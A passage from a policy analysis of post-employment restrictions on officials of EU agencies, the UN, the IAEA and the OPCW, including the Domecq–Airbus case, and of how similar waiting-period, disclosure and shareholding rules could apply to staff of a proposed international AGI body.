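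International officials also usually have immunity from trial in national courts for their official acts, which stops governments from using prosecutions to put pressure on them. The organization can waive this immunity. In November 2006 the UN Secretary-General did so for Sanjaya Bahel, a procurement officer under investigation for alleged misconduct, after American authorities requested it, according to UN News' *Annan puts in place ‘unprecedented’ employment restrictions for UN procurement staff*. Immunity should not cover a job taken after leaving, because that is not an official act. But a prosecutor who suspected that the job repaid a favor would probably need the organization's files and witnesses to prove it.

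Some staff are also on loan from governments that will take them back, so they may need to please those governments as well as the organization, even before any company offers them a job.

### The rules on paper

The European Commission's *Communication to the Commission on the publication of information concerning occupational activities* (2022) summarizes the main EU rule, Article 16 of the Staff Regulations. The United Nations bulletin *Post-employment restrictions* (2006) applies to staff in the UN's central administration who handle purchasing. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2017), which reviews organizations across the UN system, described further rules at UNICEF and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

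| Rule | Who it covers | Limits after leaving | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Staff Regulations, Article 16 | All staff; lobbying ban for senior staff | For two years, they must notify any job, and the institution can forbid or restrict it. For one year, no lobbying of old colleagues on matters they were responsible for | From a warning to, in certain cases, loss of pension rights |
| UN bulletin of 2006 | Staff personally involved in purchasing | For one year, no job with a supplier they dealt with in their last three years. For two years, no contact with the UN on others' behalf about their old purchasing matters | A note in the person's file advising against rehiring; the supplier can lose its registration |
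| UNICEF supply code | Purchasing staff | For two years, no job with a UNICEF supplier | UNICEF can disqualify the supplier |
| IAEA purchasing rule | Former staff | For two years, no job with a supplier in the same technical area, and no sales to the agency through a company of their own | No legal power over the former staff member |

Commissioners, the politicians who lead the European Commission, follow a separate code, adopted in 2018, that requires them to report new jobs for two years after leaving office, or three for a former president. The EU's treaties also allow its Court of Justice to take away a former commissioner's pension for breaching the duty of integrity. Few of the national rules allow so strong a penalty against someone who has already left.

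### Article 16 in practice

An EU official's own institution decides whether a new job is acceptable. In the Commission, the personnel department asks the units where the official worked in the last three years to describe the official's tasks, and asks the direct superior whether the job would conflict with the Commission's interests. It then drafts a decision, consults the legal service and a joint committee of management and staff, and lets the official comment on any restriction before it decides.

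Nobody outside the institution has to approve the job. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, can criticize a decision afterward but cannot overturn it. For her *Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases* (2026), her staff examined the policies of 15 agencies and 54 files from nine of them. Fourteen of the agencies said they had adopted the Commission's approach.

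Of the 54 files, 34 concerned jobs that former staff had reported, and the agencies refused one of them. In that case, the company had a contract with the agency, which feared that the move would cast doubt on its decisions about the contract. Ruth's move to Aldane would raise the same doubt. About half of the 34 jobs were in the private sector, so the agencies refused roughly 6% of those moves, close to HATVP's 4.9%. The 6% figure rests on a single case, and the Ombudsman's staff selected the files. Refusals seem to be rare in the Commission too. Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament, cites an earlier Ombudsman finding that the Commission prohibited two moves in 100 decisions.

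In another case, an agency made a staff member wait ten months, counted from the day the person last had access to sensitive information. Counting from that day fits the risk better than Britain's method of counting from the last day of service, because the wait ends sooner for someone who gives early notice and loses access to files while still in the job.

Some agencies had found ways to make conditions easier to follow or check:

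- The European Chemicals Agency sometimes gives departing staff a list of the files they may not touch. A general ban on "matters you worked on" leaves people to rely on memory.
- The European Medicines Agency can forbid former staff from contacting any of its staff individually about work. This avoids arguments over whether a call was lobbying or routine business.
- The European Food Safety Authority searches the internet for its former senior staff once a year and sends them reminders every six months for two years.

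Only four of the 15 agencies had any rules on monitoring.

### The European Defence Agency and Airbus

Jorge Domecq was chief executive of the European Defence Agency from February 2015 to 31 January 2020. The agency helps EU states develop and buy military equipment together. It reports to the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, and defense ministers sit on its board. When Domecq left, he told the agency that he was returning to his home country's foreign ministry.

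On 28 July 2020 Domecq applied for permission to take two jobs at Airbus, one of Europe's largest defense companies. He would be head of public affairs for Airbus in Spain and would advise Airbus Defence and Space, the company's military and space business, on strategy for NATO, the EU and individual countries. Domecq said that the first job concerned only Spain and that neither involved lobbying EU institutions. In *Airbus’ direct and indirect lobbying* (2021), based partly on his released application, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected that Spain belongs to the agency and that the Spanish defense minister helps to run it. It also reported that he would advise Dirk Hoke, the head of Airbus Defence and Space, who had been in contact with him while Domecq ran the agency.

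The dates come from the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Defence Agency handled the applications*, signed on 13 July 2021. Three days after Domecq applied, the agency told him that his application lacked information and that it could not decide before his planned start date. He signed a contract on 17 August anyway and began drawing a salary. He sent more details on 31 August and started work the next day.

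The agency's rules gave it 30 working days to decide, and silence would have counted as consent. The clock had been running since July, so the missing details arrived with four working days left. In that time the agency also had to consult its staff committee, which worried about the effect on staff and outsiders. On 7 September the agency approved both jobs on these conditions:

- Until 31 January 2022, Domecq could not contact Airbus's Brussels office about matters concerning the agency.
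- Until the same date, he had to stay out of any Airbus decision or task that concerned the agency's activities.
- Until 31 January 2021, he could not lobby the agency's staff on matters for which he had been responsible.

The agency gave Domecq a warning for starting his new job early. He took full responsibility at a hearing, and the EU's foreign policy chief, who heads the agency, thought disciplinary proceedings would be disproportionate.

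Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, found that the agency should have forbidden the job of strategic adviser and that the conditions it imposed were too weak for the risks it had identified. She considered both failures maladministration, the term EU law uses for poor administration.

She objected to the conditions on practical grounds. Domecq could not talk to Airbus's Brussels office about the agency, but his invitations in 2018 and 2019 had come from the parent company and from Airbus Spain and Airbus Defence and Space, the two parts of the group he was joining. The lobbying ban lasted less than five months from the approval, although the agency thought the risk of indirect lobbying would last two years. The ban also left him free to lobby other EU institutions that he had dealt with. The condition that he stay out of Airbus's work on the agency might have been effective, but the agency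 admitted that it had neither the resources nor the competence to monitor such conditions systematically.

The agency also never asked Domecq when he first heard about the jobs, even when the Ombudsman suggested it. It assumed that he heard about them after he returned to the foreign ministry. Airbus Defence and Space won contracts from the agency in 2019, while he was in office. The agency replied that he had no part in the awards and that his deputy had signed the contracts. But a chief executive can help a company without signing anything, for example by favoring research in which it has a strong position. There is no evidence that Domecq did this, but knowing when he first heard about the jobs would have helped to show whether he had a reason to.

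The Ombudsman accepted that a ban would be a heavy restriction, partly because the agency's temporary staff receive no allowance after they leave. The burden on Domecq might have been lighter, since he had gone back to a civil service post.

### The agency's reply

The Ombudsman recommended that the agency, where necessary, forbid senior staff from taking certain jobs for a limited time, such as two years. She also recommended that it publish its criteria for these bans and tell applicants for senior posts about them. Both recommendations concerned future cases, and she did not ask the agency to reopen the approval it had given Domecq.

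According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case OI/3/2021/KR*, the agency replied in October 2021 that it accepted the recommendations but not the criticism of its thoroughness, and so did not fully accept the findings of maladministration. It asked for a clearer definition of when a job becomes unacceptable. It also asked how it could monitor people when it had few resources and, unlike some EU institutions, could not cut their pensions. It did not see how it could ban lobbying of other institutions, which are separate legal entities.

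O'Reilly answered that the agency should forbid a job related to the person's last three years of work if the job could harm the agency's interests and no condition could both address the risk and be credibly monitored. Under this test, the reviewer must show that a condition can work. If ACOBA had applied this test to Laurence Lee or Damian Parmenter, it would have needed a way to check that they stayed out of Palantir's British defense business.

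Her answer on monitoring was less convincing. She suggested publishing decisions promptly so that journalists, campaigners and other institutions could watch for breaches, but outsiders who might notice a meeting with officials cannot see which internal papers a strategic adviser reads. On lobbying, she said the agency could easily have sent its decision to the Commission and the Council and let them take their own precautions. She closed the case on 28 January 2022, three days before the last time-limited conditions on Domecq ended.

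The European Defence Agency had meanwhile revised its application form and was considering written guidelines, warnings in job advertisements, and limits on access to files for staff who report a new job. It said it lacked the money for an ethics officer, but by its 2023 report it had one handling applications. It now also pauses its deadline for a decision when an application is incomplete, so applicants can no longer use up that time by sending details late.

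The European Defence Agency's revised form, *Application for authorisation to engage in an occupational activity after leaving EDA*, has questions about past meetings and contacts with the new employer. It has none about when the two sides first discussed the job, which was the information O'Reilly had found missing.

Domecq's successor, Jiří Šedivý, left on 30 April 2025, according to the European Defence Agency's *2025 Annual Report on implementation of Article 18*. Two days earlier he had applied to return to the Czech foreign ministry, and the agency approved the move on 21 May. This was an easy case, so it was a poor test of the new procedure. Domecq had also returned to a foreign ministry first, then applied to join Airbus six months later. A former official who returns to a ministry must apply again before joining a company within two years of leaving the agency.

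The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that oversees bank supervision, made similar changes after its executive director left to run a financial industry lobby group. EU Reporter describes a new policy on restrictions and prohibitions, and a procedure that immediately cuts off access to confidential information for staff known to be leaving for another job. But in November 2025 the Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission handled a senior competition official's move to a law firm, according to MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025).

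### The United Nations

Annan signed the UN's rule in December 2006, after a year of purchasing scandals. UN News reported that internal investigators had opened some 200 inquiries, and that a senior official thought the sums involved could exceed tens of millions of dollars.

The bulletin lists 13 purchasing activities, from drafting specifications to auditing the process, but its restrictions apply only to people who had a "personal, significant and substantive" part in one of them. If Ruth had bought radar for the UN, she could not join Aldane or look for a job there for a year after leaving. Most waiting periods let people arrange a job during the wait and start when it ends. While still in service, she could not ask for or accept an offer from Aldane, and if she received one, she would have to report it and stop working on the company's business. Japan's job-seeking ban is similar but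 ends when the official leaves.

Ruth would have to decide for herself whether the rule covered her, because it has no approval process, though she could ask the Ethics Office for advice. The rule covers only people involved in purchasing, so a UN official who had shaped policy on an industry could join one of its companies at once without breaching the bulletin.

The UN Joint Inspection Unit concluded from its interviews that no organization in the UN system had the legal power to enforce limits on later jobs, or any means of monitoring people who had left. It recommended writing the limits into employment contracts, which would at least give organizations grounds for legal action.

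The organizations resisted the clauses, replying in the United Nations' *Review of mechanisms and policies addressing conflict of interest* (2018) that UN pay includes nothing to compensate people for such restrictions. They also expected the clauses to discourage recruits, especially specialists on short contracts whom other employers wanted too. They had no staff to track former employees and thought a clause they could not enforce made no strategic sense. They pointed out that the inspectors had offered no evidence that such clauses work.

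The criticism about evidence is fair, but the organizations offered no evidence for their prediction about recruitment either. Their strongest argument is that people on short contracts may have to go through an unpaid wait several times in a career.

The inspectors' conclusion applies better to individuals than to companies. UNICEF writes its two-year limit into its standard supplier contract, and it had disqualified companies in a few countries for hiring former staff too soon. These are among the few penalties that any international body covered here imposed over a later job. They fell on firms that wanted to keep selling to UNICEF, which did not need a court or the former employee's cooperation to impose them. UNICEF did not mention the limit in its personnel manual or employment contract, so suppliers had clearer warning of it than staff did.

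A registration ban cannot deter a company that sells nothing to the organization, which may be the usual situation when the organization inspects an industry instead of buying from it.

### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The IAEA limits most careers at the agency to seven years, according to the UN Joint Inspection Unit. Its staff therefore know from the start that they will need another job, probably in the same technical field. Because staff must stay employable, the agency's ethics adviser takes the limit into account when they ask to attend conferences or do other outside work. Inspectors can meet future employers through these activities.

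The head of the agency's purchasing office said its two-year limit was meant to avoid giving any supplier a competitive advantage. That purpose covers someone who helped choose detectors or software for the agency. But a power company that runs a reactor under inspection may sell the agency nothing, so the limit as she described it would not stop an inspector from joining the company. The agency also bars people, for a year after they leave a supplier, from working as consultants who evaluate that supplier.

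The clearest limit on chemical weapons inspectors concerns information. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, including commercial ones whose owners have trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars the OPCW's director-general, inspectors and other staff from disclosing confidential information to unauthorized people, even after they leave. Each post also has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see. If an inspector later joined a chemical company, the OPCW could use this description to work out which secrets were at risk.

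This part of the annex does not restrict which jobs former inspectors take. A former inspector could join a competitor of a plant she had inspected, and the competitor's managers would not be authorized to hear what she had learned there. But like Japan's secrecy law, this duty mentions only disclosure, so it may not stop her from using the knowledge herself.

### People on loan and members of governing boards

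The European Medicines Agency adapts the two-year rule for national experts on loan from governments. After leaving, they need permission for new work for two years or the length of their loan, whichever is shorter, according to the agency's *Annual report 2016 on staff engaging in an occupational activity* (2017). Someone who spent six months at the agency therefore needs permission only for the next six. This period is proportionate to the time served but not always to the secrets learned, since an expert can read a company's most valuable file in the first week.

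An official on loan from a government may serve that government's interests before returning to it, though reviewers tend to treat such returns as harmless. The UN Joint Inspection Unit identified this conflict of interest among national staff of the UN's population fund who expect to return to their own civil service. The OECD requires a 12-month gap before a diplomat on its governing council can join its staff, and before a staff member can represent a government on the council. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, requires delegates on its governing body to wait 24 months before joining its staff.

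Board members are harder to control than staff. Most members of EU agencies' boards work for national authorities, so they fall under national ethics rules, which vary. Only seven of the 15 agencies in the Ombudsman's inquiry had rules on board members' later jobs, and some of the others thought they had no legal power to adopt any. Two of the EU's three financial supervisory agencies send a recommendation to the member's national employer. This can work, as when a national authority imposed the waiting period that one agency had recommended for a former board member. But the outcome depends on the home state, which may want the person at a national company.

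In *Letter from the European Ombudsman to the Chief Executive* (2026), Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, gives the European Defence Agency guidelines that cover board members as well as staff. She wants agencies to ask former board members to report new jobs for two years. Agencies should also send any recommended limits on a new job to the national authority, ideally before it starts. For staff, agencies should send the conditions directly to the new employer. She intends to apply the guidelines in future cases.

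### The EU's AI bodies

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission, so Article 16 covers its staff. An engineer who had tested a company's models and wanted to join that company within two years of leaving would have to notify the Commission. The Commission could forbid the job or attach conditions, because it would be related to the engineer's last three years of work there. The one-year lobbying ban is automatic only for senior staff. For an engineer, a lobbying ban would probably matter less than a limit on using knowledge of rival companies' models, but the Commission would find that limit much harder to check.

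A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office. Its members are not EU staff, so they come under the AI Act instead. Article 68 of the Act requires them to be independent of AI developers, to keep what they learn confidential and to publish a declaration of interests. The declaration would reveal a consulting contract that an expert already had, but not a job the expert hoped to get. The article also sets no waiting period before an expert can join a developer.

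## Staffing rules for an international AGI body

No international AGI body exists, and governments have not agreed to create one. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that in September 2026 more than 30 countries backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that urged states to explore whether they need a new AI institution. The UN General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, but Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that it is not settled who could enforce international rules. Staffing rules are easier to write now, because nobody yet holds a post that the rules would make less attractive.

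Most proposals for an international AGI body follow one of three designs. In a joint laboratory, researchers from many states would build advanced AI themselves. An inspection agency would license large training runs and check data centers, much as the IAEA checks nuclear sites. In a consortium, states would pay companies to build AGI and would own the result. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, bases this design on Intelsat, which states founded to run a global satellite network. The design affects which later jobs are risky. Laboratory researchers would know how to build the most capable systems, inspectors would know the secrets of rival companies, and consortium purchasing officials would help decide which company gets the money.

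### What the proposals contain on staff

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early proposal, has some of the strictest staff rules. It proposed a joint laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would face background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. The security section sets no length for these clauses and no pay while they last, and has no rules on shares in AI companies or staff on loan. If MAGIC's worldwide ban worked, similar projects elsewhere would already be illegal, so the clauses would matter mainly in countries that had not joined, where they would be hardest to enforce.

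Later proposals concentrate on chips, training runs and voting rights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a technical body would approve medium-sized training runs and ban larger ones. The body could track the jobs of researchers who used to work on restricted topics. But the articles that set up the body and its inspections contain no rule on its own staff's later jobs, although a former inspector would know how it finds hidden training runs. The body could easily track its former staff in the same way.

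Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, sets out a consortium in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Large companies could buy non-voting shares, so a company could own part of the organization that awards it contracts. The paper's draft treaty has no rule on staff conflicts of interest, and nothing in it would stop staff from leaving to join such a company immediately.

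For private AI auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, public registers of auditors' interests, and a ban on lead auditors holding direct financial stakes in those companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also recommends that evaluators step aside if an immediate family member owns shares in the company they are evaluating. An international body could borrow these rules, but it would need others too, because private auditors do not hold state secrets or answer to governments.

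### People and employers to cover

The rules on later jobs should depend on the confidential information a person can see, because rank is a poor guide to what they know. Britain's public registers leave out most middle-ranking officials, and an engineer who reads a laboratory's training code may know more that would help its rivals than a director does. The chemical weapons inspectorate already keeps a written description of the confidential information that the holder of each post can see. An AGI body could use such descriptions to decide who has to wait before taking another job, and could exempt its accountants and translators. If it divided secrets among small groups, as MAGIC would, fewer people would need to wait.

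Government representatives need similar limits on their later jobs. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so their officials would read companies' secrets without working for the body. Some EU agencies thought they had no power to impose such limits on their board members, so the treaty should require each state to apply them to its own representatives.

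The rules would do better to define employers by what they do, for example as any organization that trains models above a set size or plans to. A list of named companies would go out of date quickly, and a test of past dealings would miss new companies, as the French test missed Mistral AI. According to the European Ombudsman, guidance from the European Banking Authority covers employers affected by the authority's decisions and organizations that represent them. A similar rule for an AGI body would cover lobby groups and law firms as well as chip makers and cloud companies. Government AI programs should be covered too, because a state can recruit a former inspector as easily as a company can. China, for example, has recruited British pilots.

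A list this broad would leave an AI specialist with few possible employers, and EU law and some international bodies recognize a right to work. The body could reduce the burden by restricting only certain kinds of work. For example, former inspectors could teach or build medical AI until the rules allowed them to join a team that trains general models.

### Twenty-four months in a fast-moving field

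None of the studies described earlier measured how fast knowledge of AI loses its value after someone leaves a post, so the estimates below are inferred from two assumed trends. The first is that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. The second, an estimate used by Scher and colleagues, is that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

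| Wait | Doublings in task length | Growth in task length | Computing needed for the same ability, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 76% |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 58% |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times | 33% |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times | 11% |
| 36 months | 9 | 512 times | 4% |

On these assumptions, if AI systems could do tasks that take a person one day when an inspector left, they could do tasks that take about three months when she finished a 24-month wait. By then, most of the technical secrets she knew would probably be public, or other companies would have found something better. The conclusion does not depend heavily on the exact rate, since task length would still grow 11-fold in 24 months if it doubled every seven months.

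Some secrets would stay valuable for longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A company that learned of such a method two years late might still gain from using it alongside its own methods. Technical secrets would also stay valuable much longer under a treaty that stopped AI progress, because nobody could lawfully improve on them. A method that cut the computing needed to train a model would then be most valuable to somebody trying to break the treaty. A body that enforces a halt therefore needs longer limits on its officials' later jobs than one that licenses a fast-moving industry.

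The person's skills go out of date too. An engineer who spent 24 months away from the newest systems would return to tools that could handle tasks 64 times longer than the old ones could. A long wait therefore harms an honest AI researcher more than it harms a lawyer or an accountant.

There is less reason to expect contacts to lose value this fast. Sir John Sawers was still using his contacts five years after he left MI6, though investors seem to expect those of a former European commissioner to lose value sooner. Knowledge of guards, encryption keys and detection methods stays useful until the body changes them, and the body partly controls when that happens. If it replaces keys and routines soon after someone leaves, it can let that person start a new job sooner.

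For most technical staff, a wait of about 12 months looks reasonable, counted from the day they last saw a company's secrets, as one EU agency did with a ten-month wait. A ban on contacting the body on behalf of an employer could last 24 months. The duty of secrecy should last until the information is public or useless.

As Ruth's example showed, a waiting period of this length does little to prevent rewards for past favors. The draft treaty's two-inspector rule is a better safeguard, although it is meant to build trust between states. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve a monitored training run in writing before it could start, so a company that won over one would still need the other.

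### Paying people to wait

Withholding pay during a waiting period deters an official like Ruth, whose salary would double, more than it deters someone whom an AI laboratory wants. Suppose an inspector earns $150,000 a year, a laboratory offers her $600,000, and she plans to work for five more years. A 12-month wait would cut her gain from moving by 20% if paid and 27% if unpaid, compared with 20% and 40% for Ruth. An unpaid wait would therefore deter the inspector only slightly more than a paid one, and it would be hard on anyone without savings.

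Paying leavers a year's salary would cost a modest amount. If 500 staff had access to secrets and 15% of them left each year, paying all 75 leavers would cost $11.25 million. That would buy 360 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16. By comparison, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

Offering leavers work would be better still, and British departments should try this before they consider pay. A national safety institute or a university could employ a former inspector on research that uses no company's secrets, which would keep her skills up to date. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which began in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

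### Reviewers, publication and penalties

It would be safer for a small outside panel, rather than the director-general, to decide which jobs officials may take after they leave. Under the draft treaty, a council that at first consists of the United States and China would appoint the director-general and could recall him, so either government could press him to clear its own citizens. In the UK, ACOBA imposed stricter conditions on Damian Parmenter than his own ministry had recommended, and Japan keeps most former officials off the commission that polices their colleagues. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes a body to examine who controls AI companies, judges a body's independence by who can remove its members and who pays them. That test suggests giving the panel's members fixed terms and pay set in the treaty, and giving the director-general no power to dismiss them.

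The panel could apply Emily O'Reilly's test and forbid a job if nobody could credibly monitor the conditions placed on it. Many promises not to discuss a subject inside a company would fail that test.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published some officials' job moves after the limits on them had expired. An AGI body should publish the official's old post, new employer and conditions by the day the new job starts. It should also publish how many moves it refuses, as France's HATVP does. For security posts, it could instead tell the new employer and the member states privately.

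Restrictions on later jobs should bind both the former official and the new employer. UNICEF's experience suggests that companies are easier to penalize than former staff. An inspection agency could require laboratories, as a condition of their licenses, to report any hire from the agency and to keep that person away from specified work. The agency should fine a laboratory before suspending its license, since stopping a safe training run over a hiring dispute would look like an abuse of its safety powers.

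Penalties for individuals have to come from national law. The draft treaty would already require each state to punish people who do forbidden research, and a similar clause could cover former staff who sell secrets. That clause would need an exception for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues would cancel any contract term that stops someone from reporting a breach of the treaty. Without that protection, a scientist bound by a MAGIC secrecy agreement could go to prison for warning the public about a dangerous experiment.

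### Shares, recruits from laboratories and staff on loan

Shares in a former employer can create a conflict of interest while an official is still in the job. Suppose a licensing official owns $2 million of such shares. If she refuses the company a license and its value falls by 10%, she loses $200,000, more than a year's salary. The usual remedy, keeping her off that company's files, is not enough in an industry with so few leading companies, because she could also profit by refusing a license to its main rival. Staff who decide on licenses should therefore hold no direct stake in any laboratory. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly, so the body could keep recruits away from licensing until they have sold theirs.

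Under Forethought's plan, individuals could also buy shares in the consortium itself. Staff who owned shares would earn more if the consortium put models on the market sooner, so the treaty should bar staff from buying shares.

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI, and he agreed to suspend his role on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that the Commission said it had set safeguards for his possible return to industry. An official who expects to return to a suspended role has a reason to keep the company happy. This conflict of interest is harder to avoid in short appointments, because few people would give up a career for ten months' work.

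*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that if a long waiting period would exclude too many people, recent laboratory employees could answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors while somebody else leads the audit. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission on the EU's panel of AI experts, rejects such compromises and quotes a former American safety official who thought conflicts of interest should be eliminated, not managed. But it also quotes a US antitrust official who found truly neutral academic experts increasingly rare. If he is right, a body that accepted only people without conflicts might struggle to hire enough experts. It seems better to give recent laboratory employees with rare skills narrow tasks and have them publicly declare their past employers, but they are not needed for licensing decisions.

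Staff on loan may want to please a government. Under the draft treaty, the inspectors who approve a training run would represent the United States and China. Surprise inspections would use only people accepted by both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection. An inspector who wanted more of this work would have a reason not to annoy either state. The body could weaken that incentive by limiting how many inspectors a state could reject.

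Tying the limit to the length of the loan, as the European Medicines Agency does, would not be enough for inspectors. The lending state should promise not to assign a returning inspector to its own AI program, or to contracts with the companies she inspected, for the 12 months that apply to permanent staff. Other states would find this hard to check, but a written promise would give them grounds to complain if the state broke it.

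### Three posts

The table applies these choices to three posts. The periods are starting points based on the reasoning above, and nobody has tested them.

| | Inspector | Weights-security officer | Procurement chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | Training code and data of several laboratories | How the body guards its models | Bids, prices and future needs |
| Jobs that need approval | Any job with an AI developer, its suppliers or lobbyists, or a state AI program, for two years | The same jobs, plus security contractors, for two years; any job linked to a foreign government, for five | Any job with a bidder, subcontractor or investor in one, for two years |
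| Wait | 12 months from last seeing a company's secrets | Until the body has changed its procedures; between 12 and 24 months | 24 months for companies that bid in the last three years |
| Pay while waiting | Full | Full | Full |
| Who else has a duty | The laboratory, under its license | Member states, under criminal law | The company, under its contract |
| What the body publishes | Name, employer and conditions | Number of cases only | Name, employer, conditions and the value of the company's contracts |

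Suppose a laboratory offers the inspector a job on 1 January. She reports it to the ethics office that day and loses access to every company's files. She trains new inspectors until the end of March, then leaves, and can start at the laboratory the following January, after nine months at home or in research. She should have to wait just as long to join any other laboratory, since other laboratories would gain the most from what she knows about a competitor. The Ombudsman found that some EU agencies encourage staff to report job talks to an ethics team first, which may be easier than telling a manager.

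The body would also have to decide how long an inspector stays with one company. Regular rotation would make inspectors less likely to grow close to the people they check, but it would give each inspector access to several companies' secrets rather than just one company's. Rotating one member of each pair of inspectors at a time would be a reasonable compromise.

The weights-security officer protects a trained model's weights, the files that contain the model. Under Forethought's plan, each founding member would hold an encrypted part of the weights, and two thirds of the members would have to agree to unlock the model. No single officer could give the model away, but one who knew where the parts were and how the members combined them could help a thief. Publishing the names of former officers would give foreign intelligence services a list of people to approach, so the body should publish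 only the number of cases. China's recruitment of British pilots is a good reason to extend the duty to report foreign jobs beyond two years.

Ruth, who now buys AI development for the consortium, could be the procurement chief. Member states would choose the winning laboratory by a two-thirds vote, but her staff would write the specification and compare the bids. If three laboratories bid, she could not join any of them for 24 months. Her wait is longer than the inspector's mainly because her influence and contacts matter more than her technical knowledge. It should also harm her career less, because buying skills probably become outdated more slowly than research skills. Given the American findings on renegotiation, she should also stay out of any later talks on the price of contracts she handled.

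### The case against strict rules

Strict rules on later jobs could leave the body without the people it needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that far fewer are critical to developing the most capable models. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. A body that hired 250 experts from the leading companies would need about one in twenty of their technical staff. It could not match the companies' pay, and it would also be asking recruits to accept a limit on their next job. The Ombudsman accepts that such limits can discourage technology specialists from working for the EU.

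The evidence on this is thin, and none of it measures how a 12-month wait would affect an AI researcher with a job offer from a laboratory. Kalmenovitz and colleagues predicted that abolishing an American limit on contacting former colleagues would barely affect recruitment, though some officials gave up pay to avoid that limit. The evidence supports contact limits more strongly than it supports long waits, so the body should impose waits only on people who see secrets or choose contractors.

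The pool of candidates may also be larger than it looks. An inspector who checks that a company's training code uses approved methods needs to understand the code but does not need to be able to design a leading model, so candidates would not be limited to Luan's 150 people. Regroup Playbook reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international work on pacing AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than taking a pay cut, but it suggests that some of them might consider working for such a body.

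An AGI body could also offer permanent posts to inspectors and security officers so that fewer of them would have to leave, whereas the IAEA has a seven-year limit. It could set salaries from the start to compensate staff for the restrictions on their later jobs, which UN organizations do not do.

The body could also collect the missing evidence by asking everyone who turns down a post why they did so, and comparing the answers for posts with and without a waiting period. If many good candidates gave the waiting period as a reason, the body could shorten it for posts whose secrets go out of date fastest.
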